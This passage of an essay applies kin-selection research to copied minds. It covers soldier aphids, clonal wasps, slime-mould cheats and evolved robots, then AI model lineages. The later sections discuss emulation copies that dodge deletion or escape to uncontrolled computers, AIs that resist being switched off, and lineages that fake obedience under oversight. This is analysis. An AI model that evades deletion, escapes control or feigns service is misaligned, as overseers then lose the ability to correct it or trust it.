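Clonal aphids that don't produce soldiers may not benefit enough from them to make up for the lost reproduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony has 100 aphids and can turn ten of them into sterile soldiers, which always stop a predator that would otherwise destroy the colony. If the predator comes to one colony in five, colonies without soldiers keep an average of 80 reproducing aphids and those with soldiers keep 90. If it comes to one colony in twenty, the averages are 95 and 90, and selection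 acts against soldiers even though the sisters are exact copies.

*Pemphigus*, a genus of gall-forming aphids, shows some of the conditions that raise the benefit. *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids* found more investment in defence where aphids live more densely, where they stay in the gall longer, and where the winged adults take longer to leave. Small openings in the gall also go with stronger defence, perhaps because a few soldiers can guard them. The study treats pressure from predators as the central cause but describes it as understudied.

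*Positive geographic correlation between soldiers' weapon size and defensive prowess* found that soldiers of the aphid *Ceratovacuna japonica* defended better in some populations than in others nearby. It proposes that soldiers with large weapons take a lot of resources to produce, so aggressive clones become rarer where there are few predators. This fits the pattern, but the study did not test it by changing the number of predators. If it is right, selection can reduce sacrifice as easily as it produces it. A lineage in Shulman's market would face a similar change if operators could keep one copy at its peak all day and no longer gained much by deleting and restarting it.

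### Wasps with a caste for fighting

The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its egg inside the egg of a moth. The moth egg hatches into a caterpillar, and the wasp's egg divides into more than a thousand genetically identical embryos. Most become larvae that eat the caterpillar and turn into adult wasps. Others become soldiers with long bodies and fighting jaws. They attack competitors inside the caterpillar and die once their siblings have finished eating it.

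A female egg typically produces 30 to 50 soldiers by the caterpillar's fourth stage of growth, and the brood goes on to produce about 1,400 adults. Even if every soldier could otherwise have become an adult, the clone would lose only about 3% of its adults. Soldiers benefit the clone if they improve the brood's chance of survival by slightly more than that.

Several wasps may lay eggs in one caterpillar, so the soldiers can meet anything from full sisters to unrelated wasps. In 2004, entomologists ran an experiment to separate the effects of relatedness and competition for food. They took caterpillars that already contained a female brood and injected each with a mass of embryos from another egg, stained with a fluorescent dye. Any soldier that bit these embryos then had dye in its gut. In half the experiment, the caterpillars had starved for two days, which reduced the number of adult wasps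 a brood could produce from 1,206 to 485.

| Embryos injected | Relatedness to the soldiers | Well-fed caterpillars in which soldiers attacked | Starved caterpillars in which soldiers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sisters from another egg | About 0.75 | 18% | 12% |
| Brothers | About 0.25 | 52% | 50% |
| Unrelated females | 0 | 76% | 80% |
| Unrelated males | 0 | 77% | 76% |

The soldiers spared sisters and attacked brothers less than strangers. Scarcer food had no detectable effect on their attacks. They rarely bit gonad tissue from another caterpillar, which the researchers had injected as a control, so they were not simply attacking anything foreign.

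A later experiment with the same species found the opposite. Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, put single soldiers in a dish with embryos of the opposite sex and watched them for an hour. In half of the 244 encounters, the father of the female brood came from the mother's own strain. In the rest he came from a laboratory strain, which made the soldier and the embryos less closely related. Soldiers of both sexes attacked the closer relatives more often.

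Dunn and colleagues suggest that a brood with an outside father may be a sign that mates are scarce, which would make embryos of the opposite sex worth sparing. They also suggest that the soldiers' behaviour may be a side effect of how they recognise other species. Both explanations are speculative. The earlier experiment compared siblings with strangers, while the later one compared closer siblings with slightly more distant ones. Together, they make it doubtful that soldiers measure relatedness finely, but neither casts doubt on soldiers giving up reproduction for their own clone. For exact copies, the difference between clone-mates and strangers matters more than these finer differences.

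### Cells that give up reproduction

The cells of an animal's body are also clones of one another, and most of them will leave no descendants after the body dies. The volvocine algae show how a colony can benefit from this division of labour. Their cells can't swim and reproduce at the same time for long. Howe and colleagues explain that every cell of *Gonium*, a genus in this group, does both jobs and has to switch between them, which limits how large and complex a colony can become. In *Volvox*, some cells specialise in swimming and others in reproducing, so the colony does both at once. The swimming cells can pass on their genes only through the reproductive cells.

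*Gonium* also forms its groups by cell division, so its cells are as closely related as those of *Volvox*. The difference again lies in what a colony gains, since the larger *Volvox* colonies presumably benefit more from cells that do nothing but swim.

*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) tests whether relatedness matters in such cases by comparing 168 species that form groups of cells. In 149 of them, groups form when daughter cells stay with their mother, so the cells are clones. In the other 19, separate cells come together, so a group may contain several genotypes. The species represent 17 of the 25 known independent origins of multicellular life.

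The researchers first asked whether each species had become obligately multicellular, meaning that its cells can complete their life cycle only as part of a group. Nine of the twelve lineages with clonal groups had done so, compared with none of the five whose groups form when cells gather together. If those nine were distributed at random among the seventeen lineages, the chance of all nine being clonal would be about 1 in 110. This calculation is cruder than the study's own, which used the species' family tree to account for shared ancestry and reached the same conclusion.

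| Trait | Clonal groups compared with groups that may be mixed | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate multicellularity | 9 of 12 lineages against 0 of 5 | Yes |
| Number of cell types | About 6 times as many | Yes |
| Having any sterile cells | About twice as likely | Yes |
| Share of cells that are sterile, where there are any | About 3 times as high | No |
| Number of cells in the group | About 100 times as many | No |

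The last two differences are large but vary so much between species that they could be due to chance. Sterile cells also appear in groups whose members are not all clones, so perfect relatedness is not necessary for sacrifice. Perfect relatedness makes sacrifice more likely, and it seems to matter most for the step after which cells can no longer live alone.

Howe and colleagues go further, stating that complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell evolved only in groups formed by clonal division. This is true of the known cases, but there are only five: animals, fungi, plants, red algae and brown algae. Fisher and colleagues found no significant correlation between relatedness and complexity, as distinct from obligate multicellularity. They attributed this to the small number of origins.

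Relatedness is also hard to separate from other effects of starting a group from one cell. The cells share a developmental history, which may help them coordinate. Fisher and colleagues answer that shared history explains how cells can specialise, whereas relatedness explains why selection favours it. The distinction is reasonable, but a lineage of emulations that restarts its members from one saved state would get both advantages. We cannot tell from the comparative data how much the lineage would lose if its members had the same goals but did not start from the same state.

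### Keeping the option to leave

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* shows how a small departure from clonality might matter. Its cells feed separately until conditions become harsh, then gather into a fruiting body. Some form a stalk and die, and the stalk helps disperse the others as spores. Howe and colleagues give the average relatedness in natural populations as 0.98, yet the species has never become obligately multicellular.

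Fisher and colleagues offer an explanation based on relatedness, which also bears on whether copies would run away. In a clone, a cell is exactly as closely related to its neighbours' offspring as to its own. If helping is even slightly more efficient than reproducing alone, helping always spreads the cell's genes better, and the ability to live alone has no value for them. If relatedness is lower, a cell may at some time in its life do better on its own, so selection preserves its ability to leave. When all the members of a group can leave, they are unlikely to become wholly dependent on one another.

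An average relatedness of 0.98 changes this calculation only slightly, because the benefit of helping must then exceed the cost by 2% instead of by any amount. The average could include a minority of fruiting bodies where two unrelated clones meet and relatedness is much lower. But *Dictyostelium* may stay flexible simply because its cells do well alone when food is plentiful.

Baker's yeast supports this second possibility. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Fisher and Regenberg, 2019) describes two ways yeast cells form groups. The gene *FLO11* makes a protein that sticks only to cells with the same protein and keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers, so the resulting groups are clones. Another gene, *FLO1*, makes a protein that sticks to a sugar on the surface of any yeast cell, so the groups may include unrelated cells, some of which are protected by the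 group without making the protein.

Yeast can form groups with a relatedness of 1, but its cells can still live alone. They join together when nutrients run short or alcohol builds up, and separate again later. Fisher and Regenberg think that selection has probably favoured single cells in some conditions and groups in others. Similarly, an emulation that worked for its lineage on weekdays and for itself at weekends might be perfectly related to its colleagues and still keep every skill it needed to live without them.

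### Teams of identical robots

Experiments with programs avoid some difficulties of comparing species because the experimenter can copy a program exactly, decide which programs work together, and set how much harm and benefit a sacrifice causes.

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes how Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller evolved teams of robots to collect tokens. Ten robots, each about the size of a sugar cube, moved around an arena with a white wall on one side. A robot could push a small token to the wall by itself and earn one point. Pushing a large token there took at least two robots and earned one point for every member of the team.

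A robot that helped push a large token therefore got no more points than it would have got from a small one, and it also had to find a partner. But the team got ten points instead of one. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that teams of unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while teams of relatives evolved to push the large ones at the expense of each robot's own score.

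In another version, the arena contained only large tokens, and the robots evolved to push them together. Cooperating required no sacrifice because there were no small tokens to give up. This version therefore provides very little evidence about what the robots would do for one another when they had something to lose.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, the same group later varied relatedness separately from how much an altruist gave up. Each team had eight robots and eight food items. When a robot had pushed an item to the white wall, its program determined whether it kept the reward or shared it among the other seven. The program was a small neural network, a set of simple units joined by 33 connections whose strengths served as the robot's genes. These strengths began at random, so the first robots could hardly find the wall.

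When the ratio of cost to benefit was one quarter, an item was worth 1 to a robot that kept it, or 4 in total to its teammates if the robot shared it. In a team where every robot delivered one item, each got 1 if all kept their rewards and 4 if all shared. A robot that kept its reward while its teammates shared would get 5, so sharing was a sacrifice.

The researchers set relatedness by choosing which robots to copy. A team of eight copies of one robot had a relatedness of 1. Another team had three copies each of two robots and two copies of a third, so any two teammates picked at random had a one in four chance of being copies of each other. The researchers tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, running 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for each of the 25 combinations. After 500 generations, robots shared most of their food whenever relatedness was higher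 than the ratio of cost to benefit, and kept most of it when relatedness was lower.

When the two were exactly equal, the average level of sharing stayed near the initial 50%, but populations under identical conditions diverged. They varied more than ten times as much as populations on either side of the threshold. If the benefits of sacrifice only just made up for the losses, lineages of copies might likewise develop quite different habits by chance.

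The robots had no single gene for sharing. Mutations that changed how well a robot collected food sometimes also changed how much it shared, and about 40% of the mutations tested altered performance by more than a quarter. Hamilton's rule still predicted the outcome. This makes the result more relevant to emulations, whose willingness to be deleted would also depend on many parts of a complicated network.

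The experimenters nevertheless built in several conditions that favour a clean result. The benefits of sharing were additive, so one robot's sharing was worth the same whatever the others did. All 1,600 robots competed for places in the next generation, so a generous team could grow at the expense of other teams. Because each team of clones started from a single genome, a mutant that kept its food would have had seven teammates that did the same. The experiment shows that the rule works for copied programs under these conditions, but not how often a market would provide them. Robots that shared also gave up only some of their descendants and were never immediately deleted for sharing.

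### Programs that become sterile

Some experiments do produce sterile programs. They use digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete in a simulated world. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (2014), Heather Goldsby and colleagues treated groups of these programs as multicellular bodies. The programs could evolve to perform computations that made their group reproduce faster, but performing them also damaged a program's code, much as some of a living cell's work can damage its DNA.

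When this damage was moderate, some members of a group evolved to do most of the damaging work and to stop founding new groups, while others stayed idle and kept their code intact for the next generation. Surprisingly, the damaging work became concentrated in a few members before they lost the ability to reproduce. Sterility may therefore have been only a small disadvantage when it evolved, because a damaged program would have made a poor founder anyway. For copies, this suggests that sacrifice evolves most easily among members whose prospects have already declined, such as a degraded copy shortly before its reset.

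The experimenters designed the groups to reproduce as units, so the result shows what selection can do to the groups' members, but not that programs would form such groups by themselves.

Experiments with digital organisms have also tested which programs a self-sacrificing program evolves to help. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2011), Jeff Clune and colleagues let several kinds of altruist compete. Some helped their relatives, some helped programs whose code was more similar to their own than a typical relative's, and some helped programs that carried the gene for altruism. Selection always favoured the most accurate method available. Kinship was a less useful guide than whether the recipient would help others in turn.

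When all the altruists that recognised one another had the same marker, their generosity did not increase, because a stingy program could carry the marker as easily as a generous one. Generosity rose steadily only when a mutation that changed a program's generosity also changed its marker. A lineage that identified loyal members by a shared name would have the same problem once some members had changed. Testing each copy's willingness to make sacrifices would be more accurate but would take more work.

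### Helping without relatedness

The unrelated robots in these experiments had no way to repay one another, so they may have had too little chance to evolve cooperation through reciprocity. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots that could repay help. The robots collected food in pairs and sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot took an average of 2,000 units of time to get free by itself, or 400 if its partner stood beside it. A helper therefore gave up about 400 units of foraging time to save its partner about 1,600.

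In one condition each robot worked with a copy of itself, and in the other with a random member of the population. After 500 generations in ten separate simulations of each condition, the robots paired with copies sought out stuck partners and freed them nearly four times as often as they would have by accident. The robots paired with random partners avoided the stuck ones. The pairs of copies also collected more food on average.

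André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots a memory of how often their partner had helped them, and let them evolve for another 2,000 generations. The robots never evolved reciprocity, which would have meant helping only partners who had helped them. The researchers could breed reciprocal robots by rewarding the behaviour directly, and reciprocity persisted in a population when they added about one such robot per generation. But it took at least 15 separate mutations to turn a selfish robot into an effective reciprocator, and the first few made a robot worse at finding food without bringing it any help.

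This result only partly supports Shulman's emphasis on relatedness. Unlike the robots, emulated people would start with the human abilities to make bargains, remember favours and punish cheats, so they would not have to evolve reciprocity from nothing. Hanson's contracts depend on those abilities.

André and Nolfi tested more directly what happens to copies when a lineage mixes with others. They filled ten populations with robots they had bred to help any partner in need, then paired the robots at random for 1,000 generations to see whether they would evolve to help only those that returned the favour. In every population, the robots stopped helping before that could happen.

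## How does cheating arise inside a clone, and what holds it down?

André and Nolfi's robots lost their helpfulness when they were paired at random with strangers. A lineage that never meets strangers can lose it too, because its own members change. Cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and emulations learn. Eventually, one member of a group that began as exact copies may benefit from the others' sacrifice without contributing its share. Biologists call such a variant a cheat, without implying intent.

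Hamilton's argument about new mutants implies that selection inside the group favours a cheat as soon as it arises. Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, write that for a clonal group the question is "when, not if" cheating lineages will emerge. The important question is then how far they spread before something stops them.

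### One cheat in ten thousand

Suppose an office runs 10,000 emulations from one saved state, and one of them starts to dodge deletion. Its descendants outgrow the rest by 10% in each copying cycle. They make up about 0.07% of the office after 20 cycles, 3% after 60, half after about 97, and 90% after 120. Their share keeps growing even though the office does less work as fewer members accept deletion.

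Now suppose the operator restarts the office every 20 cycles from one member chosen at random. Biologists call this a bottleneck, where a new group starts from a single cell or, here, a single saved state. The chance of choosing a cheat is about 7 in 10,000. Otherwise the office starts again with only willing members.

The restart does not make cheats any rarer across many offices. If 10,000 offices restart in this way, about 7 will consist entirely of cheats, so the overall share is still 7 in 10,000. But those cheats now work only with other cheats. The differences that used to lie within offices now lie between them, where selection works against cheating. If an office of cheats founds only a third as many new offices as a willing one, and a new cheat arises in every willing office each round, cheating offices will settle at about one in a thousand.

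The operator has to restart the office before cheats become common. After 100 cycles, 58% of the members would be cheats, and so would 58% of the founders. The operator also has to restart it from few members. With 100 founders, there would be a 6.5% chance of including at least one cheat. An office with one cheat among its 100 founders would be 6% cheats by the next restart, and the next 100 founders would almost certainly include some.

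A 10% advantage may be low for software. If the cheat's descendants doubled relative to the others in each cycle, they would make up half the office after 14 cycles and 99% after 20, so the restart would come too late. But the example assumes that the advantage never shrinks, and in experiments it often does.

### A fungus that stopped joining up

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested these ideas on *Neurospora crassa*, a fungus that grows as a network of fine filaments. Where two colonies touch, their filaments can fuse, and nuclei, which carry the genes, then move through the joint network. A nucleus can get into many spores while contributing little to the network that feeds them, so here nuclei are the members that cooperate or cheat.

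The researchers kept sixteen cultures and moved 1% of each culture's spores to a fresh tube twice a week. Eight cultures were an ordinary strain whose young colonies all fused, so each tube soon contained a single colony descended from many spores. The other eight were a mutant that cannot fuse, so each spore grew into its own colony. After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, spore production had fallen in all eight fusing cultures, on average threefold. It had not changed significantly in the non-fusing cultures.

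Every fusing culture contained cheats. Grown alone, the cheats produced fewer spores than their ancestor, in one case about 64 times fewer. But when the researchers mixed cheat spores with nine times as many ancestor spores, most cheats made up more than their share of the next generation. The two cheats tested against a strain they could not fuse with had no significant advantage.

Every colony in both treatments started from a single spore, but this bottleneck didn't protect the fusing cultures because their colonies merged again almost at once. Similarly, an operator might start every office from one saved state and then lose the benefit by pooling the offices' computers and pay.

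The other cultures, kept at high relatedness, did not stay entirely uniform either. Three of the eight contained variants that produced few spores, and in all three the variants' share rose over ten further transfers, in one case from 12% to 28%. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that these variants may live partly on enzymes that leak from neighbouring colonies. They did not measure how well the variants competed, so it isn't certain that the variants were cheats.

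Grum-Grzhimaylo, Bastiaans and colleagues (2021), in *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus*, sequenced the cheats and found that all eight fusing cultures had evolved cheats with mutations in fusion genes. Cheating depends on fusion, but these cheats can still do it because cooperative filaments fuse with them, even though they hardly ever start a fusion themselves. Filaments rich in cheat nuclei join the feeding network less often, so they are more likely to grow up into the air and make spores.

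A fusion mutant made in the laboratory gained from this only while it was below about 30% of the mixture. Above that share, the network broke into patches, and the patches with more cooperators produced more spores. Cooperators also survived alongside the cheats in seven of the eight cultures in the earlier experiment, so cheats can damage a group badly without taking it over.

The sequencing also exposes a weakness in the original comparison. The damaged gene in six of the eight cultures was *soft*, which was already defective in the strain Bastiaans and colleagues used to test high relatedness. That strain could not evolve the most common kind of cheating because it had already lost the ability to fuse. The experiment is good evidence that cheats need something shared to exploit, but it doesn't show how well a fungus that could fuse would do if it fused only with its own clone.

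The same process may spoil laboratory stocks. Grum-Grzhimaylo and colleagues warn that maintaining a culture by serial transfer, moving spores from tube to tube instead of returning to frozen stocks, may gradually reduce its performance. *Identification of a common secondary mutation in the Neurospora crassa knockout collection* reports that similar mutants turn up in all *Neurospora* laboratories, and speculates that serial transfer may have helped one of them spread.

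### Amoebae that could no longer fruit

In 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and a colleague published an experiment on the slime mould *Dictyostelium* that avoids the fungus experiment's weakness. About a fifth of the slime mould's cells die to make the stalk of the fruiting body, and a cheat is a cell lineage that gets more than its share into the spores. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) studied the same amoebae again with modern sequencing in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*.

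In the 2011 experiment, researchers started 24 lines from one clone. In each round, a million spores hatched, fed on bacteria, starved and formed fruiting bodies. The researchers then mixed the new spores thoroughly before taking the next million, so a new cheat nearly always had cooperators around it. After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the two were mixed. On average, 31% of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body by themselves, and in the worst line 69% could not.

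The non-fruiting amoebae might have spread for some other reason, such as being better at catching bacteria. To check this, Walker and colleagues examined amoebae from a similar experiment in which researchers moved them to new plates every 48 hours, before they could gather into groups. Among about 2,000 clones, none had completely lost the ability to fruit, and about 3% made misshapen fruiting bodies. This is good evidence that the advantage came from the social stage, but it is weakened because the first experiment used a laboratory strain and the second used wild amoebae.

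Walker and colleagues found mutations in 29 genes. Twenty-eight of these had one small mutation each, but *grlG*, which encodes a membrane receptor, had 15 different mutations across 14 of the 24 lines. Such repetition is hard to explain by chance. In the lines they checked, about 89% of non-fruiting clones carried a mutation in the first half of the gene, compared with 4% of fruiting clones. Mutations in the second half had also spread, but amoebae with those mutations often fruited normally.

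Walker and colleagues suggest that all these mutations may help amoebae to cheat, while only some also prevent them from fruiting alone. A facultative cheat is one that still behaves normally among its own kind. From an earlier screen of mutant amoebae, researchers predicted more than 100 genes whose loss would produce one. A bottleneck has less effect on these cheats, because a group made up entirely of them does well. A similar emulation would exploit cooperative colleagues but work properly in an office of copies like itself, so an operator who tested it only there would notice nothing wrong.

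Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes a second experiment by the 2011 team, which bears on how often cheats arise. The researchers grew 90 lines of amoebae without letting them fruit, and repeatedly restarted each line from one amoeba picked at random so that selection had little chance to remove bad mutations. After almost a thousand generations, none of the lines had lost the ability to fruit. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the rate of such losses is very unlikely to be above about 1 in 30,000 per generation.

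From this, the team calculated that a group grown from one amoeba could divide for 100 generations or more before cheats became a problem. A hundred doublings would produce about 10^30 cells, far more than a blue whale has. But the calculation is less reassuring for bodies that keep replacing their cells after they stop growing, because at one division every three days, 100 generations take less than a year. If an operator restarted an emulation every morning from its state the previous evening, it would reach its hundredth generation in just over three months.

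Cheats that cannot fruit alone are rare or absent in the wild. In *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, Gilbert, Foster and colleagues report finding none in more than 2,000 wild clones, and they attribute this to high relatedness. Of the 75 wild fruiting bodies they examined, 69 contained a single clone. *Does high relatedness promote cheater-free multicellularity* reports that cheats spread in laboratory populations at low relatedness, but not when experimenters controlled growth and dispersal to keep relatives together.

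Relatedness can also change which strains succeed for reasons other than cheating. *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* describes an experiment that began with equal shares of eight strains, whose success differed between high and low relatedness.

### Cheats that die with their victims

Cheats can spread when a group lives on for a long time without a fresh start. Howe and colleagues describe chronic *Pseudomonas* infections in patients' lungs, where mutants that no longer release iron-binding molecules spread rapidly. These mutants use the molecules their neighbours release, as in Griffin's mixed cultures.

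The patient's own cells can cheat too. Tumour cells do so by multiplying at the body's expense, often fatally. A cell that grows faster than its neighbours is not necessarily cheating, however. In fruit fly embryos, vigorous cells replace weaker ones as a normal part of development, and the whole body benefits.

Howe and colleagues argue that cancer cells are "short-sighted" cheats because, unlike most cheats, they have no reproductive future. A tumour's evolution starts from scratch in each patient and usually ends when the patient dies. Conditions within a tumour also vary so much, and change so fast, that selection does not push in one direction for long. The body's defences, by contrast, have improved over many generations. As a result, cancer cells can evolve simple abilities, such as spreading to other organs more easily, but not complicated ones.

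A few cancers have escaped this limit. Transmissible tumours pass from one dog, Tasmanian devil or clam to another, so selection can keep improving them after the first host dies. They have adaptations for evading the defences of new hosts. The equivalent in a lineage of copies would be a cheat that got onto a computer its operator did not control, because deleting the office it came from would no longer end its evolution.

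Cheats may also cooperate with one another. Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, describe a breast cancer that could expand fully only when it contained two kinds of cell, one of which supplied a growth signal the other needed. They expect new cheats to arise among cooperating cancer cells too, and these may even drive the cancer to extinction. Runaway emulations might similarly be loyal to one another, at least for a while.

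### Closing the other routes

Most mutant cells in a human body leave no descendants in the next generation, because the body separates the cells that produce eggs and sperm (the germ line) from all the rest. The roundworm *C. elegans* does this after four cell divisions. Removing the germ line's founding cells from an eight-cell embryo produces a worm that grows normally but has no eggs or sperm. After the separation, a mutation in a skin cell cannot pass to the offspring, so earlier separation gives cheats less time to get into the germ line.

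A cheat can still arise within the germ line. The stem cells that make sperm keep dividing throughout a man's life, and mutations that make them divide faster become overrepresented in his sperm. Some of these mutations cause developmental disorders, which are more common in the children of older fathers. Every cell in the child carries the mutation, so although the cheat has passed through the bottleneck, it no longer has normal cells to outcompete.

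Honeybees rely more on policing. A queen mates with many males, so relatedness among her workers is fairly low, and we might expect many of them to lay eggs. Other workers quickly remove any such eggs. They also feed most larvae a diet that makes them develop into workers instead of queens. Howe and colleagues compare this with the way a mammal's immune system suppresses cancers. They think policing can reduce conflict but probably could not have reduced it enough for free-living cells to evolve into bodies.

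A cheat can also harm itself. If the same gene is needed for both cooperation and survival, a mutation that stops cooperation also makes the mutant less likely to survive. Biologists call a gene's effect on more than one trait pleiotropy. Bentley and colleagues simulated groups that each grew from one cell to 200 and then kept replacing their cells. Each trait had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each division.

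| How often losing cooperation also means losing the survival trait | When cheats reach a quarter of the group |
|---|---|
| Never | About day 25 |
| Half the time | About day 40 |
| Always | Not within 50 days |

This safeguard is disputed. An earlier theoretical paper concluded that links between traits evolve only where kin selection already maintains cooperation, and that they add very little to it. Bentley and colleagues reply that the earlier model did not let groups live long enough for cheats to become a threat. In their model, groups with linked traits replace the others if groups last long enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about lifespan, and the links should matter most in groups that go a long time without a bottleneck. The best evidence for such links comes from cancer research, which finds that abnormal growth in a cell often triggers that cell's death.

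Hanson doubted that values separate neatly from the rest of a mind, and if he was right, that would help the lineage. If an accountant's willingness to be deleted depends on the same connections as her skill, a copy that loses the willingness may also lose some of the skill and fail to pay its rent. If engineers learned to edit loyalty without affecting anything else, it would also become possible to create a disloyal copy that was just as good at its job.

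### Animals that do without a bottleneck

Many animals last for long periods without regular fresh starts from a single cell. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, buds off a new individual every few days and only occasionally reproduces sexually. Many sea stars and worms can split in two. Laboratories have kept asexual strains of one flatworm for decades. These worms reproduce only by splitting, so each new worm starts with many cells, yet they seem to function as well as their sexual relatives. Many of these animals also have no separate germ line, since some of their adult cells can still produce both body parts and eggs or sperm.

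Howe and colleagues give several possible reasons why cheats have not ruined animals that reproduce by splitting. Even a rare sexual generation might be enough to reset the group, and biologists may have missed it in species that appear to have none. Cheats may need very many cell divisions to become established. Lineages that give up bottlenecks may also do well for a time and then die out, which would explain why exclusively splitting species seem rare. The flatworms show some sign of the expected trouble, because asexual ones carry more varied mitochondrial DNA than sexual ones, which gives selection among cells more to act on. But nobody has yet followed such variants long enough to see whether cheats spread.

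### What would count as a safeguard in software?

Copies are not cells, and each of these safeguards has several possible counterparts.

| In living things | The question for a lineage of copies |
|---|---|
| Mutation | What changes a copy enough after the fork that it stops accepting deletion, and how often does this happen? |
| Bottleneck | Does a new group start from one saved state or from many running copies, and how often? |
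| Colonies that stay separate | Do groups started from single states later pool their computers, memories or earnings? |
| Germ line | Can a working copy become the template for later copies, or do they all come from a state that does no other work? |
| Policing | Who finds and deletes unauthorised copies, and could the inspectors have changed in the same way? |
| Linked traits | Does a copy that stops accepting deletion also lose the skills or access it needs to multiply? |
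| Death of the body | If the operator deletes a whole group, can a cheat already have moved elsewhere? |

The answers depend partly on which state the operator restarts from. Restarting from the original saved state, as in Shulman's evening resets, corresponds to using the frozen stock, while restarting from one of today's copies corresponds to moving spores from tube to tube.

Another danger is a change that affects most copies at once, which the cells' safeguards hardly address. Picking a single founder often avoids harmful mutations because they are rare and usually arise in one cell at a time. But copies made from the same state and given the same work may all have much the same experiences. If a month of preparing tax returns makes one copy resent its deletion, it may well do the same to most of the others. A founder picked at random would probably share the resentment, and an operator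 could remove it only by going back to a state saved before the month began.

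## Are AI models under the kind of selection the argument needs?

Nobody has built an emulation, but companies already run very many copies of AI models. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns an input into a response. Whoever holds the file can run it on as many computers as they can pay for, and can stop any copy. Besides copying and deletion, Shulman's argument requires that copies inherit differences that affect which lineages grow.

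### What copies of a model inherit

| What somebody copies | Where differences come from | What decides how far it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | New training runs | The developer's choice to release or retire the model, customers' demand, the supply of hardware |
| A fine-tuned version, meaning weights after extra training for some purpose | The examples and goals chosen for the extra training | The customers who pay to run it |
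| A prompt, the written instructions a copy receives before it starts | Edits by people or by other copies | Whoever finds the instructions useful and reuses them |
| Memory, the notes a copy saves for later | Each copy's own work | Whether anybody gives the notes to other copies |

Two copies of the same weights, one preparing a tax return and the other designing a flood barrier, differ only in the work they are doing. If neither keeps a memory, those differences disappear when the jobs end, and the next job starts from the same file. This is the tightest possible bottleneck. A copy that shirked would not pass that behavior on to later copies, so cheats like those among the amoebae could hardly spread within the lineage. Selection would have to act between models, or between versions of a model.

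The conditions are easier to meet here. Hendrycks (2023) argued early on, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that companies adapt models to different purposes, successful models spread, and later models resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks also counts it as inheritance when a company trains a new model from scratch, without copying the old one's weights, but reuses its design and data.

### Breeding and going feral

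Hendrycks expects this process to produce selfish AIs. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. A lineage whose copies accept deletion for one another can therefore be selfish in his sense.

In one of his examples, which seems to contradict Shulman, an AI so entangled in a firm's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance is likelier to survive than one that is simple to switch off. But an office could delete the accountant's copies every hour and still find it very hard to replace her with the rival bookkeeper. Selection could therefore favour both copies that are easy to delete one at a time and a lineage that is hard to get rid of.

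Hendrycks also argues that AIs are much more closely related to one another than to people, so kin selection would make them favour their own kind. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, since it requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be smaller than relatedness, but the bigger problem is that he compares AIs with people. Relatedness is measured relative to competitors. If models from two companies compete mainly with other models, the features that all models share don't count towards relatedness, which may then be near zero between the two. In that case, kin selection predicts that copies of one model will make sacrifices for each other, but not that AIs in general will favour one another. Hendrycks's prediction would fit better if humans and AIs competed for the same places, as he expects them to when AIs take over human work.

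Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because people decided to develop and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild, so these systems were domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

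Market competition does not necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish carelessness. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque, but they note that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding heredity.

They also note that AI developers borrow improvements from one another, so the lineages are not fully separate. This weakens Shulman's argument too, since a lineage soon stops pulling ahead if other developers copy its training methods.

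Boudry and Friederich argue that the idea of a clever model working out what its breeders want and pretending to have it presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that a truly Darwinian version would have to go unnoticed for many generations. But selection can favour the appearance of obedience without any copy intending to deceive. Lo and Zhao (2026), two MIT researchers, give an example in their working paper *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. People cut the growth of any lineage they judge to be serving itself, but they misjudge one case in ten. Really serving people lowers a lineage's growth by 10%, faking it by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. The lineage that really serves people grows fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, a lineage that openly serves itself grows faster. Above it, a lineage that fakes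 service grows faster, because real service and the occasional wrongful penalty together reduce growth more than faking does.

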